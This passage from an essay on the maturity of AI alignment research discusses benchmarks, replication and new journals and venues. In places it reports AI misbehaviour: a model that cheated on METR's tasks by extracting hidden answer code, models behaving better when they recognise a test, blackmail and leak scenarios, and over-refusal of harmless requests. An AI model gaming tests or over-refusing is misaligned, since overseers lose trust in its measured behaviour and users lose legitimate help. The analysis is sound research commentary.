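Some researchers disagree with the premise that all the lists share, so their objections can't appear as items on a list of alignment problems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls for more scrutiny of the assumptions behind alignment research and of the opportunities lost by pursuing its technical approaches.

The convergence is therefore real but shallow. In 2022, each of the existing lists had between two and six authors. By 2026, a much larger and more varied group could name the same few problems, and a newcomer from any of the main institutions would recognise them. Researchers have made less progress towards agreeing on how to state those problems. They agree on what counts as a solution mainly where they know the answer in advance, such as when they have trained a fault into a model or held back a task's true reward.

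## Standard methods, benchmarks and replication

Researchers who disagree about what would count as solving alignment can still agree on how to test an AI system. If two teams each built a warehouse agent that lets people switch it off, other researchers could read both papers, try both designs, and over several years adopt one and forget the other. Or someone could write 500 simulated shutdown tests, count how many shutdowns each agent accepts, and announce a winner the same day.

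Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, distinguish slow organic evaluation from quick formal evaluation. In organic evaluation, no central body judges the work. Reviewers accept a paper, and other researchers then decide what it is worth by using or ignoring it. They weigh many values at once, such as novelty, robustness and cost, so the time this takes is unpredictable. Formal evaluation needs a central body that picks the task, a standard procedure, and very few measures of success, often only one. It gives a clear answer quickly, but only about what it measures.

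### How contests ended an argument in AI

AI research developed organically for about thirty years and then stalled. John McCarthy thought intelligence rested on formal logic, while Marvin Minsky thought it would emerge from many limited modules interacting. They had been close colleagues at MIT, but this disagreement drove them apart, and no experiment could settle it. DARPA, the American defence research agency, gave the leading groups millions of dollars a year and asked for little in return.

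In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed a speech recognition contest in which teams would write programs to transcribe new recordings. The team with the most words right would win the grant, and every team had to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical model won easily. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and counting correct words was a crude test that ignored meaning, but it settled the dispute between the two approaches after years of debate had failed to.

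Koch and Peterson argue that AI research lost variety in reaching this consensus. They interviewed 45 people from across the field's history and traced five approaches through 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a contest to label photographs, and from 2013 papers on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, multiplied. Work on the other approaches stayed level while the field grew. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture and attribute it partly to career incentives, because when a paper needs a record score, the safest project is a small improvement on the method that holds the record.

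Their own history complicates the claim. Benchmarks dominated AI from 1987 to 2011 while several rival approaches flourished, so benchmarks alone did not produce the narrowness. It came after cheap graphics chips and huge datasets gave one approach an advantage the others couldn't match, and there is no field with the same chips but no benchmarks to compare against. The abstract of the revised version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, fits the dates better. It describes a symbiosis in which benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which deep learning was good at, and the opacity of deep learning made other kinds of judgment harder. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks, including that they favour big companies, but calls their success in driving progress undeniable.

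Agreement based on benchmarks is an odd sign of a paradigm, because benchmark scores show researchers who is ahead but not why. The AI researcher François Chollet told Koch and Peterson, "we're not doing science here. We're doing engineering."

### What alignment researchers share

In 2022 alignment researchers already had some common tests, such as TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to get a model to repeat popular misconceptions. They have since gained common software too, as the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations, in 2024. Inspect splits an evaluation into a set of tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them, and a scorer, so one group can run another group's test without rebuilding it. For example, AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful job an AI agent will carry out, has an official Inspect version.

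Auditing has become partly automatic too. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, one model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour from another, and a third model grades the transcripts. Petri can cover far more conversations than a person could read, but its results depend on how well the third model grades.

The benchmarks themselves differ in how settled they are:

- **Refusal.** HarmBench and SORRY-Bench test whether a model turns down harmful requests. OR-Bench tests for the opposite fault, refusing harmless requests that merely look dangerous.
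- **Honesty.** TruthfulQA checks whether answers are true. MASK, from 2025, asks a model what it believes, puts it under pressure to say otherwise, and checks whether the two statements conflict.
- **Interpretability.** The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, also from 2025, scores methods on whether they find the parts of a model that cause its behaviour. As with sparse autoencoders, there is no complete answer key for a commercial model.

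Alignment has many tests and nobody with the authority to choose among them, whereas DARPA chose one speech test and paid researchers to test their systems on it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions a catalogue of 40 benchmarks for agent safety alone, and a review of 210 safety benchmarks that found recurring gaps between what the tests measure and the risks their makers claim to address.

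### Safety scores that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, covering mathematics, reading and general knowledge, and put them on a common scale. Each model's capability score was the weighted combination of these results on which the models differed most, which captured 71% of the variation in scores. For each safety benchmark, they then compared the models' safety ranking with their capability ranking using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

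Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and they counted any correlation below 0.40 as low. Each benchmark in the table is scored so that higher means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
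| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Scalable oversight | 0.78 |
| BBQ, unambiguous questions | Social bias | 0.77 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers people prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text games | −0.50 |
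| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's views | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. For example, a company could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model and report this as progress on honesty.

The result is convincing for TruthfulQA and ETHICS, but less so for the two oversight benchmarks. Researchers use GPQA's hard science questions to test whether a weak supervisor can get true answers from a stronger model. That experiment measures how much the supervision helps, whereas Ren and colleagues measured how well models answered the questions unaided. They note a similar limitation of their analysis of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The score correlated with accuracy at 0.96 across chat models, but it may still show which of two techniques works better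 on a single model.

The low correlations are also less certain than they look. Discrim-Eval's correlation of 0.33 is based on 26 models, so its 95% confidence interval, by a standard approximation, is roughly −0.06 to 0.64. The upper end is close to the average for capability benchmarks.

Ren and colleagues then defined AI safety research as research whose goals can be empirically separated from general capability. This is boundary work, and it would exclude training from human feedback, the most widely copied achievement in alignment, because the two benchmarks of human preference correlate with capability at 0.79 and 0.62. One can accept the correlations but reject the definition, since a more capable model may repeat fewer falsehoods, which benefits users even if safety researchers deserve no credit for it.

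### Whether tests with the same name agree

A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it claims to measure. Psychologists check this partly by comparing test results. Two tests of anxiety should rank people similarly, and a test of anxiety should agree less with a test of arithmetic. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied both checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Thirty-nine of the benchmarks were about safety, and the team grouped them under seven concepts, such as bias and refusal.

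Safety benchmarks that Desai and colleagues grouped under the same concept often agreed only weakly. Some of the benchmarks may be bad tests, or their makers may have meant different things by the same word, and the researchers can't always tell which. They also chose the concept labels themselves, and the labels were fairly broad. BBQ is a clearer case, because its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias benchmark developers report when they release a commercial model.

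Measures of refusal are more consistent. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses eight safety benchmarks on 134 models and finds that they measure three abilities. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively with the hardest version of OR-Bench, at between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. A high refusal score therefore partly reflects a general tendency to refuse. TruthfulQA measures a separate ability that is almost unrelated to refusal, which makes a single "safety score" hard to interpret.

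Wang and colleagues reran four benchmarks for AI agents with the original code. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model records of what an agent did and asks whether each was unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision P (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall R (the share of unsafe records caught):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.69. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models, all of which could distinguish some safe records from unsafe ones.

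They also ranked the same 18 models on R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent, a test of whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in their data. The rankings differed. The smallest Llama model came first on AgentHarm, with 0.89 out of 1, yet it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe. AgentHarm's score falls with each part of a harmful task that the agent completes, so an agent that refuses and an agent that isn't capable enough to finish can get the same score. Lack of ability can't fully explain the Llama model's result, because another weak model, Mistral-Nemo, scored only 0.35.

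In an early version of this comparison, with seven models, those better at resisting harmful tasks tended to be worse at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so conclusions from a handful of models are unreliable.

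Two teams using different models and tests have reported evidence of the same pattern, in which more capable models do worse on some tests of behaviour. In 2024 Ren and colleagues suggested that scores on benchmarks of ethical knowledge rise with capability, while scores on some benchmarks of behaviour fall. Wang and colleagues found that models with more academic knowledge were less safe in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak secrets, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety.

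Such audits can't simply end in a list of good benchmarks because, as Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, validity belongs to a conclusion drawn from a score, together with the assumptions it needs. Even to conclude that a model will do as well on new cases of the same kind, researchers normally assume that the test data played no part in building the model and are a fair and large enough sample of those cases. In alignment, the assumption of a fair sample is the hardest to defend, because a model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

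### One model and three time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, produces one of the best-known measurements in the field, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

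METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but two other rules are possible, and they lead to very different results.

| How cheating attempts count | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
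|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds on 30% of the tasks, so its horizon is probably under 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 70% and the horizon is longer. If the four cheating attempts are dropped, it succeeds on three out of six and the horizon is about 20 hours, but that estimate is based on much less evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval for its horizon is more than five years of full-time work.

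METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it, so the usual rule can understate its ability. Counting exploits as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR also believes that a task's wording affects how often models cheat, so different instructions might have changed the result for the same model.

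METR was measuring capability with a standard method that had a published procedure and a settled rule for handling cheating. The rule did little harm while cheating was rare, but when a model cheated often, the method no longer measured capability reliably. Any alignment benchmark has the same weakness if a model can raise its score by cheating.

### Counting independent checks

A result becomes safe to build on when people who had no part in it have tried to reproduce it. To find out how often this happens, Navaie (2026) ran a pilot for a larger study, described in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie alone read ten alignment papers, four on human feedback, three on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and other safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but only one met the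 standard for openness about materials, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim.

Zero out of ten doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, and Navaie gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0 to 27.8%. The interval contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is worked out from p itself. With an observed rate of 0 and ten papers, the condition is

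p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10).

Squaring both sides gives p² ≤ 3.84p(1 − p)/10. Dividing by p and multiplying by 10 gives 10p ≤ 3.84(1 − p), so 13.84p ≤ 3.84, and p is at most 0.278. The simpler formula in many textbooks puts the observed rate into the standard error instead. Here that is √(0 × 1/10) = 0, so the interval would run from 0 to 0, even though ten papers can't show that the rate is exactly zero.

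If the true rate were 27.8%, ten randomly chosen papers would include no case of the practice about 4% of the time. Navaie concludes that the practice can't be common. But the interval accounts only for sampling error, and a second reader might have coded some papers differently. Navaie calls the figures indicative and is preparing a sample of at least 30 papers with two coders.

A bigger sample won't fix the pilot's main flaw, which is that a paper can't cite replications published after it. Other teams usually replicate a result after reading about it, so a field in which rivals promptly checked every finding could still score close to zero. The pilot measures whether authors arranged an outside check before publishing, which is worth knowing but much rarer in any science than replication after publication.

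Navaie's separate audit scored eight influential papers, including Christiano and Leike's 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons and the InstructGPT paper. The coders could use only the papers and the materials their authors had linked, so the scores could miss later replications. The four papers on human feedback averaged 0.75 out of 2 for independent verification, though other laboratories have since rebuilt the method many times.

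Several other checks would also escape the pilot's measure:

- More than one team has reproduced emergent misalignment since the original paper.
- Desai and colleagues confirmed in 2026 what Ren and colleagues had found in 2024, that a BBQ score can reflect reasoning more than bias. They also cite a factor analysis from 2023 that pointed the same way.
- Wang and colleagues' reruns tested AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge years after their release in some cases, on models their makers had not all been able to use.
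- An earlier check with 12 models had found that benchmarks for agents agree poorly, and Wang and colleagues found the same with 18.

The measure also misses failures. For example, the first papers on sparse autoencoders could not have cited the later finding that features vary between autoencoders.

A fairer test would take a random sample of alignment papers from 2022 and another from 2024, search the two years after each paper's publication for attempts by separate teams to reproduce its main result, and record how many succeeded. Using the same two-year period would make the groups comparable, although papers from 2026 could not be assessed until 2028. The test would still miss attempts that nobody published.

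Navaie proposes a code of eight principles. Researchers would have to commission at least one independent team to try to refute any major safety claim. The requirements would increase with the stakes, from labelling conjectures in exploratory work to following the full code for claims that justify releasing a system. Authors could withhold dangerous material if a named committee signed the reasons and set a date to reconsider. Funders would reserve perhaps 5% to 10% of their safety budgets for attempts at refutation. Navaie expects few companies to adopt the code on their own, since it would slow them down relative to their competitors.

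Kuhn thought that scientists argue about explicit rules of method mostly before they share a paradigm, or when they have begun to doubt one, because researchers who trust their exemplars seldom need the rules spelled out. On that view, a proposal to write down how alignment research should work is mild evidence that the field is still unsettled. But Navaie takes medicine and aviation as models. Those fields have written rules because mistakes kill people, and alignment researchers could want a code for the same reason even if they agreed about everything else.

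## Journals, conferences and workshops

If alignment researchers adopted a code like Navaie's, someone would still have to reject papers that broke it. In most disciplines, journals do this. A journal certifies results, so that a reader who can't check a proof knows that someone competent has. It trains reviewers, who learn a field's standards by applying them to other people's papers. It keeps a permanent record, so that everyone cites the same version of a result. Its rejections also show authors where the editors think the field ends.

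A conference or a website can do the same work, so how a venue operates matters more than what it is called. To judge one, it helps to ask:

- Who decides what appears there, and are they independent of the authors?
- What do they reject?
- Do rival schools submit their work and accept the verdicts?
- Does anyone's job depend on publishing there?

The job market affects whether researchers send a venue their best work. The Sooty Empiric's *Journal Prestige Advice for Graduate Students* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, explains how a ranking of journals can sustain itself. Readers judge researchers by where they publish, so authors send what they guess are their strongest papers to the journals with the best reputations. Some reviewers then set a higher bar at those journals. The philosopher doubts that journals are good guides to quality, but warns that avoiding peer review can count against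 a young scholar.

### The forum that replaced a journal

The Alignment Forum opened in beta in July 2018 and in full that October. Much of the early discussion had taken place on LessWrong, where newcomers could follow it, but Arnold argued in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that researchers also needed a "semi-private forum". A wiki entry by Pablo (2022) quotes the founders' explanation that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal instead. They thought an online forum could allow faster and more thorough review, and could help researchers with very different approaches settle on standards and methods.

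The forum published quickly, and by 2022 it held much of the field's work, but its review was weak. The editors of the new Alignment Journal complain that a few popular posts get deep scrutiny while most get little expert attention, and that universities give experts no credit for providing it. An earlier proposal, *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, had also said that deep feedback was hard to get on arXiv or the forum. One commenter doubted that a journal would help, saying that the only useful thing peer reviewers had done for their physics papers was spot a typo in an equation.

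Companies also publish alignment research on their own websites. In September 2026 OpenAI released six reports of misaligned behaviour in its models, under a new framework for disclosing such cases before it has fully explained them. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, the company said its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often held cases back until it could report several together. Outsiders benefit from faster disclosure, but OpenAI chooses which cases meet its criteria, and no outside editor can reject a report or ask for another control experiment.

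Researchers copy good work wherever it appears. The main papers on human feedback came out at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Anthropic put its superposition paper on its own website, and *Nature* published the emergent misalignment result in 2026. None of these papers had to satisfy editors who specialise in alignment.

### The Alignment Journal

In early 2026 Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national information technology laboratory, and Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, announced a peer-reviewed journal for alignment. They expected the first submissions in April at the earliest, and hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after receiving them. The journal began by inviting selected authors and planned to open to everyone in October. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone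 could submit.

MacKinlay and Riedel run operations as managing editors, and eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. For most papers, a senior editor recruits an action editor to lead the review. The full board hears appeals. Seven advisers help with strategy but do not handle papers. An adviser can agree to hear complaints against the editors.

The boards include people from different schools of thought. Among the senior editors are Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe agents and was once a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who studies how machines can learn what people want; and Benjamin Van Roy, who works at both Stanford and Google DeepMind. The advisers include Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons, and Victoria Krakovna, who works on safety at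 Google DeepMind. At least four of the fifteen board members and advisers work at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so the journal's independence from its authors will sometimes depend on how it handles conflicts of interest.

Philanthropic donors fund the journal. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools donations, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave more money, and NTT Research, Riedel's employer, gave in-kind support. The journal currently belongs to Principles of Intelligence, a non-profit that also runs ILIAD, a conference series on mathematical approaches to alignment. The editors plan to make the journal an independent non-profit.

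Its most unusual feature is that it pays reviewers. Before launch, the Alignment Journal published a possible pay scale:

- $100 plus $20 per page, doubled if the review is excellent
- $100 for each week before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's strengths and faults

The base pay for reviewing a 20-page paper is $100 + 20 × $20 = $500. An ordinary review submitted a week early earns $600. A reviewer who submits an excellent review two weeks early and also writes the abstract earns 2 × $500 + $200 + $300 = $1,500.

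The editors had tried a simpler pay scale for the proceedings of ILIAD's 2025 conference, at a cost of about $850 a paper. First reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors' replies, and the early-submission bonus doesn't address that delay. The editors also note that government employees and students on some visas can't take the money, though they can have it donated to a charity. They add that outsiders might see the scheme as "just another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money".

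Reviewers stay anonymous while they argue with the authors, but if the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default. They can choose whether to sign the reviewer abstract. Naming reviewers gives them credit for good work and makes a careless recommendation embarrassing. However, a reviewer who unfairly gets a good paper rejected stays anonymous, because the journal only names reviewers of papers it accepts. The editors acknowledge this weakness.

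A reviewer abstract from the 2025 proceedings shows what readers can learn beyond the fact that a paper was accepted. Daniel Herrmann reviewed a paper by Demski on updateless decision theory, an account of rational choice that interests the foundations school. Herrmann told readers that the paper's theorems rely on strong assumptions and that they might find the proofs anticlimactic. He thought its real contribution was to define a fair decision problem. He wrote that agreement on such a definition might make decision theories easier to compare, because many ways of evaluating them already assume an answer to the question in dispute. Kuhn described schools before a paradigm as being in much the same position.

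### What the journal turns away

The Alignment Journal expects each paper to make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The claim can be a theorem, a formal framework, a procedure with an analysed guarantee, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome when they support or test such a claim. Papers must also be correct and improve researchers' principled understanding of intelligent systems. Each one should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read at the time.

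One of the first papers under review, *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, makes a claim of this kind. Suppose the warehouse owner cares equally about cost and safety, and asks two AI reviewers to vote on each plan an agent proposes. One reviewer cares only about cost and the other only about safety, so neither is aligned with the owner. But if both report that a plan is better than the present arrangement by their own standards, it must also be better for the owner.

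If the owner accepts plans with one disapproval, a dangerous plan can pass with only the cost reviewer's approval. With two reviewers of each kind, the owner can safely accept one disapproval, since at least one reviewer of each kind has still approved. The paper's general result, which does not depend on any current AI model, is that a panel can tolerate k disapprovals exactly when, whichever k reviewers are removed, the owner's interests are still a weighted sum of the remaining reviewers' interests, with nonnegative weights, plus a term that is nonnegative for every possible plan.

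The journal declines several common kinds of paper without sending them to reviewers:

- interpretability results that report what was found in a model, with no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of what models can do, or tend to do, with no theoretical or conceptual advance
- benchmark and dataset papers
- unprincipled training methods judged mainly by performance
- attacks and defences that don't engage with theory
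- agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis

The editors have not ruled on the well-known papers in the table, so its verdicts are guesses from the wording of the rules.

| Work | Likely outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Toy Models of Superposition | Review | Its explanation applies to any network with more features than neurons |
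| Direct preference optimisation | Review | It rests on a derivation |
| Emergent misalignment | Probably review | Rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier systems are welcome, and the effect recurs across models |
| Towards Monosemanticity | Probably decline | It mainly reports features found in one small model |
| TruthfulQA and HarmBench | Decline | They are benchmarks |
| Anthropic's automated researchers | Probably decline | Scores show which training methods worked |

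The rules exclude much of what alignment researchers now publish. Interpretability and evaluations made up half of Arb Research's 2025 catalogue. Some of those papers make general claims and could pass, but the typical paper in either category describes particular models. Similar limits apply to work on training and attacks. Agent foundations, corrigibility and other theory, which fit the journal's aims most clearly, made up 8% of the catalogue. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an earlier catalogue, listed theory as only one of four groups.

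The journal is unlikely to review papers on governance, ethics or security engineering for now. Early on, the organisers said they had no plans yet to take replications of experiments, but refutations are welcome under the published rules. A team that repeats an experiment may therefore have a paper for the journal if it gets a different result, but probably not if it confirms the original.

The editors' main reason is that empirical work can already be published elsewhere. In their view, machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in capability over lasting understanding, rely on rushed reviewers, and often don't support work outside conventional computer science. General journals are slow and seldom have expertise in the alignment literature. A careful theoretical paper can therefore be too rigorous for a blog post and unsuited to a conference. The organisers also worried that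 a new journal in a disputed field would suffer if outsiders thought it lacked rigour, which was one reason they were cautious about speculative philosophy. Weak submissions are a smaller worry so far, and Riedel expects the editors to reject them by hand for now.

Evidence supports the editors' suspicion of scores. Ren and colleagues found that several safety benchmarks mostly track capability, so a paper that reports only a higher score may tell readers little about alignment. Companies also replace their models quickly, so a description of last year's model has limited use.

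But the rule also favors one side in a dispute about how to make AI safe. The journal is especially interested in approaches that might apply to superintelligent systems unlike today's. Many empirical researchers expect to make progress by repairing each model and carrying the lessons to the next. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, says developers can improve their safeguards "incrementally with our models". On that view, a study of one model's faults is part of the main work, even if nobody reads it two years later. But if the last step to superintelligence allows no repairs, only results that outlast today's models will be much help.

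On 22 October the homepage of the Alignment Journal showed four papers under review and no published ones. The papers needed nine reviewers between them and had three. Any researcher can volunteer to review a listed paper, but the editors choose. All four papers suit the journal's theoretical taste:

- *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents* gives the result about panels of reviewers.
- *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* finds conditions under which training that looks successful would still release an agent whose goals lead to catastrophe once it becomes powerful enough.
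- *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends an earlier theorem.
- *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review* surveys the limits of more than twenty methods for controlling a superintelligent system, including the shutdown button.

The paper on world models is the most encouraging of them by Kuhn's standard. An earlier paper proved that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals must contain a model of its surroundings, which an outsider can approximately reconstruct by questioning the agent. That proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and can see everything relevant around it. The new paper removes both assumptions and weakens the requirement that the agent be general. Other mathematicians can check its proof whatever they think about AI risk. One such paper is a small sign, but it is the kind of puzzle-solving that a theoretical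 journal would need to publish regularly.

### The other venues

Several conferences and workshops now take alignment research, and most of them are new.

| Venue | First held | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| SaTML | 2023 | Peer-reviewed papers on security, privacy and fairness in machine learning |
| FAR.AI Alignment Workshops | 2023 | Talks and discussion among invited researchers |
| ILIAD | 2024 | Mathematical work on alignment, with reviewed proceedings from 2025 |
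| AAAI track on AI alignment | 2025 | Peer-reviewed papers inside a large general AI conference |
| IASEAI conference | 2025 | Research and debate on both AI safety and AI ethics |

SaTML, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, mainly serves security researchers, so it counts towards alignment's maturity only if the field's boundary is drawn widely. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has also set up a journal on AI security and privacy, which suits papers on attacks that the Alignment Journal would decline. IASEAI, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, brings together safety and ethics researchers, who Roytburg and Miller found publish mostly apart, and so tests whether they will judge one another's work.

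FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, runs workshops where researchers from different companies and universities can meet. A talk there is weak certification of the research, because nobody has to accept or reject a finished paper. The AAAI track requires that decision, and it lists alignment by name in the programme of a large, established AI conference.

The big machine learning conferences have also changed how they classify alignment. When ICLR, one of the largest, took submissions in autumn 2022, it listed AI safety as an example in brackets under social aspects of machine learning. For its 2025 conference, it put alignment first in the name of a subject area that also covered fairness, safety, privacy and societal questions. So organisers now expect enough alignment papers to name a subject area after them, though they still group alignment with AI ethics.

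### What a missing journal would have shown

In 2022 a researcher with an alignment result could post it on the forum or arXiv, or submit it to a machine learning conference whose reviewers might not know the subject. NeurIPS hosted a workshop on machine learning safety that December, but workshop papers count for little when universities hire. The graduate-seminar essay listed journals and regular conferences among the things AI safety still lacked, and it was largely right about venues devoted to alignment.

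A computer scientist could reply that the earlier lack of an alignment journal proved nothing. The most important machine learning papers appear at conferences, and researchers build careers on them, so a field that grew out of machine learning doesn't need a journal to mature. This objection is strong. If alignment could mature without a journal, the opening of one in October 2026 is also weak evidence that it has matured.

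Machine learning conferences do for alignment only part of what they do for machine learning. Most reviewers at a large conference are also authors there, so they can judge whether an alignment paper is good machine learning. They are less able to judge whether it is progress toward aligning a system that people can't check, and alignment needs its own specialists for that.

The objection also does not apply well to the theorists. Many come from mathematics, physics or philosophy, where journals carry much more weight than they do in machine learning, and the journal's editors say that computer science conferences often have no place for the theorists' work. The lack of a suitable journal in 2022 was therefore a real gap for them.

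Hiring has changed the least. The Alignment Journal gives its papers permanent identifiers and forbids authors to publish the same work elsewhere, partly so that universities will count the papers. A student who sends it a strong paper gives up the chance to publish it at NeurIPS, which hiring committees already recognise. The student can publish a shorter version at a conference first, but the journal then expects a substantial extension, such as new theoretical results. Students are safer sending their best work elsewhere until committees recognise the journal, but committees are unlikely to recognise it until it has published strong work. The editors hope that fast, careful reviews and awards for the best papers will persuade some authors to submit strong work before then.

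Rival schools have more places to meet in 2026 than in 2022, and the new journal's editors come from several schools. But empirical researchers can succeed at machine learning conferences without the journal, and theorists now have a better venue than those conferences. If each group keeps to its own venue, the new journal could make the two less likely to review each other's papers. The journal's list of papers under review is public, so outsiders can see whether empirical researchers start to submit.

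## Measuring agreement from citations and texts

A journal's submission list shows which researchers will let the same editors judge their work. Reference lists come closer to Kuhn's test because they show whose results researchers use. If two teams with rival designs for the warehouse agent start from the same earlier papers, they share at least part of a paradigm, whatever they think of each other's agents. A computer can compare thousands of reference lists and abstracts without understanding them. Sociologists of science have tried for more than fifty years to measure agreement from such comparisons.

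### The hierarchy of the sciences

The French philosopher Auguste Comte (1798–1857) arranged the sciences in order from mathematics to sociology, and thought the later ones were less developed because their subjects were more complex. In the modern version of this hierarchy, researchers are supposed to reach agreement most easily in physics, less easily in biology, and least easily in the social sciences.

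Academics mostly agree on how to rank disciplines from "hard" to "soft". Physicists and sociologists alike put physics and chemistry at the hard end and sociology and political science at the soft end, according to *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016). But alignment is too new to have a settled reputation, so anyone judging whether it has a paradigm needs something to measure.

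*The Hierarchy of the Sciences?* (Cole, 1983) draws on seven years of Cole's studies comparing the natural and social sciences. It separates a field's core from its research frontier. The core is the small number of theories that nearly everyone in the field considers important and that undergraduate textbooks teach. The frontier is where researchers produce new results, most of which their colleagues will soon forget. Cole found that physics has a larger and firmer core than sociology. At the frontier, evidence such as reviewers' ratings of grant applications to the US National Science Foundation showed about as much disagreement in one field as in another.

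If Cole was right, arguments over new alignment papers don't show that the field is immature, since physicists argue over new papers too. Maturity would show in the core, and the seven alignment curricula shared only a small one. Most automatic measures sample recent papers, so they mostly measure the frontier instead of the core.

In 1994 the sociologist Randall Collins described the hard sciences as "high-consensus, rapid-discovery science". He thought that agreement and rapid discovery produce each other, whereas Kuhn had thought that agreement comes first and makes quick progress possible. In Collins's account, new research technology lets scientists observe things nobody has seen before. They earn more credit for reporting these than for contesting old results, and they stop arguing largely to move on to new discoveries.

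Alignment researchers keep making new findings because every few months companies release models that misbehave in new ways. But each new model replaces the thing under study, whereas a better telescope shows more of the same moon. Researchers may stop arguing about why GPT-4o went wrong because people no longer use it, without having settled the question. Alignment could therefore have the rapid discovery Collins describes without the consensus, and measures that detect only rapid discovery would overstate agreement in the field.

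Fanelli (2010) tested the hierarchy of the sciences by counting how often papers reported support for their own hypotheses, which happened more often in the softer fields. Fanelli and Glänzel ran one of the broadest tests in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* (2013). They took 28,893 papers published at the start of 2012 in twelve disciplines and measured features that earlier writers had connected with consensus. Where people agree on the background, for example, papers should be shorter and cite fewer books, because authors have less to explain and defend.

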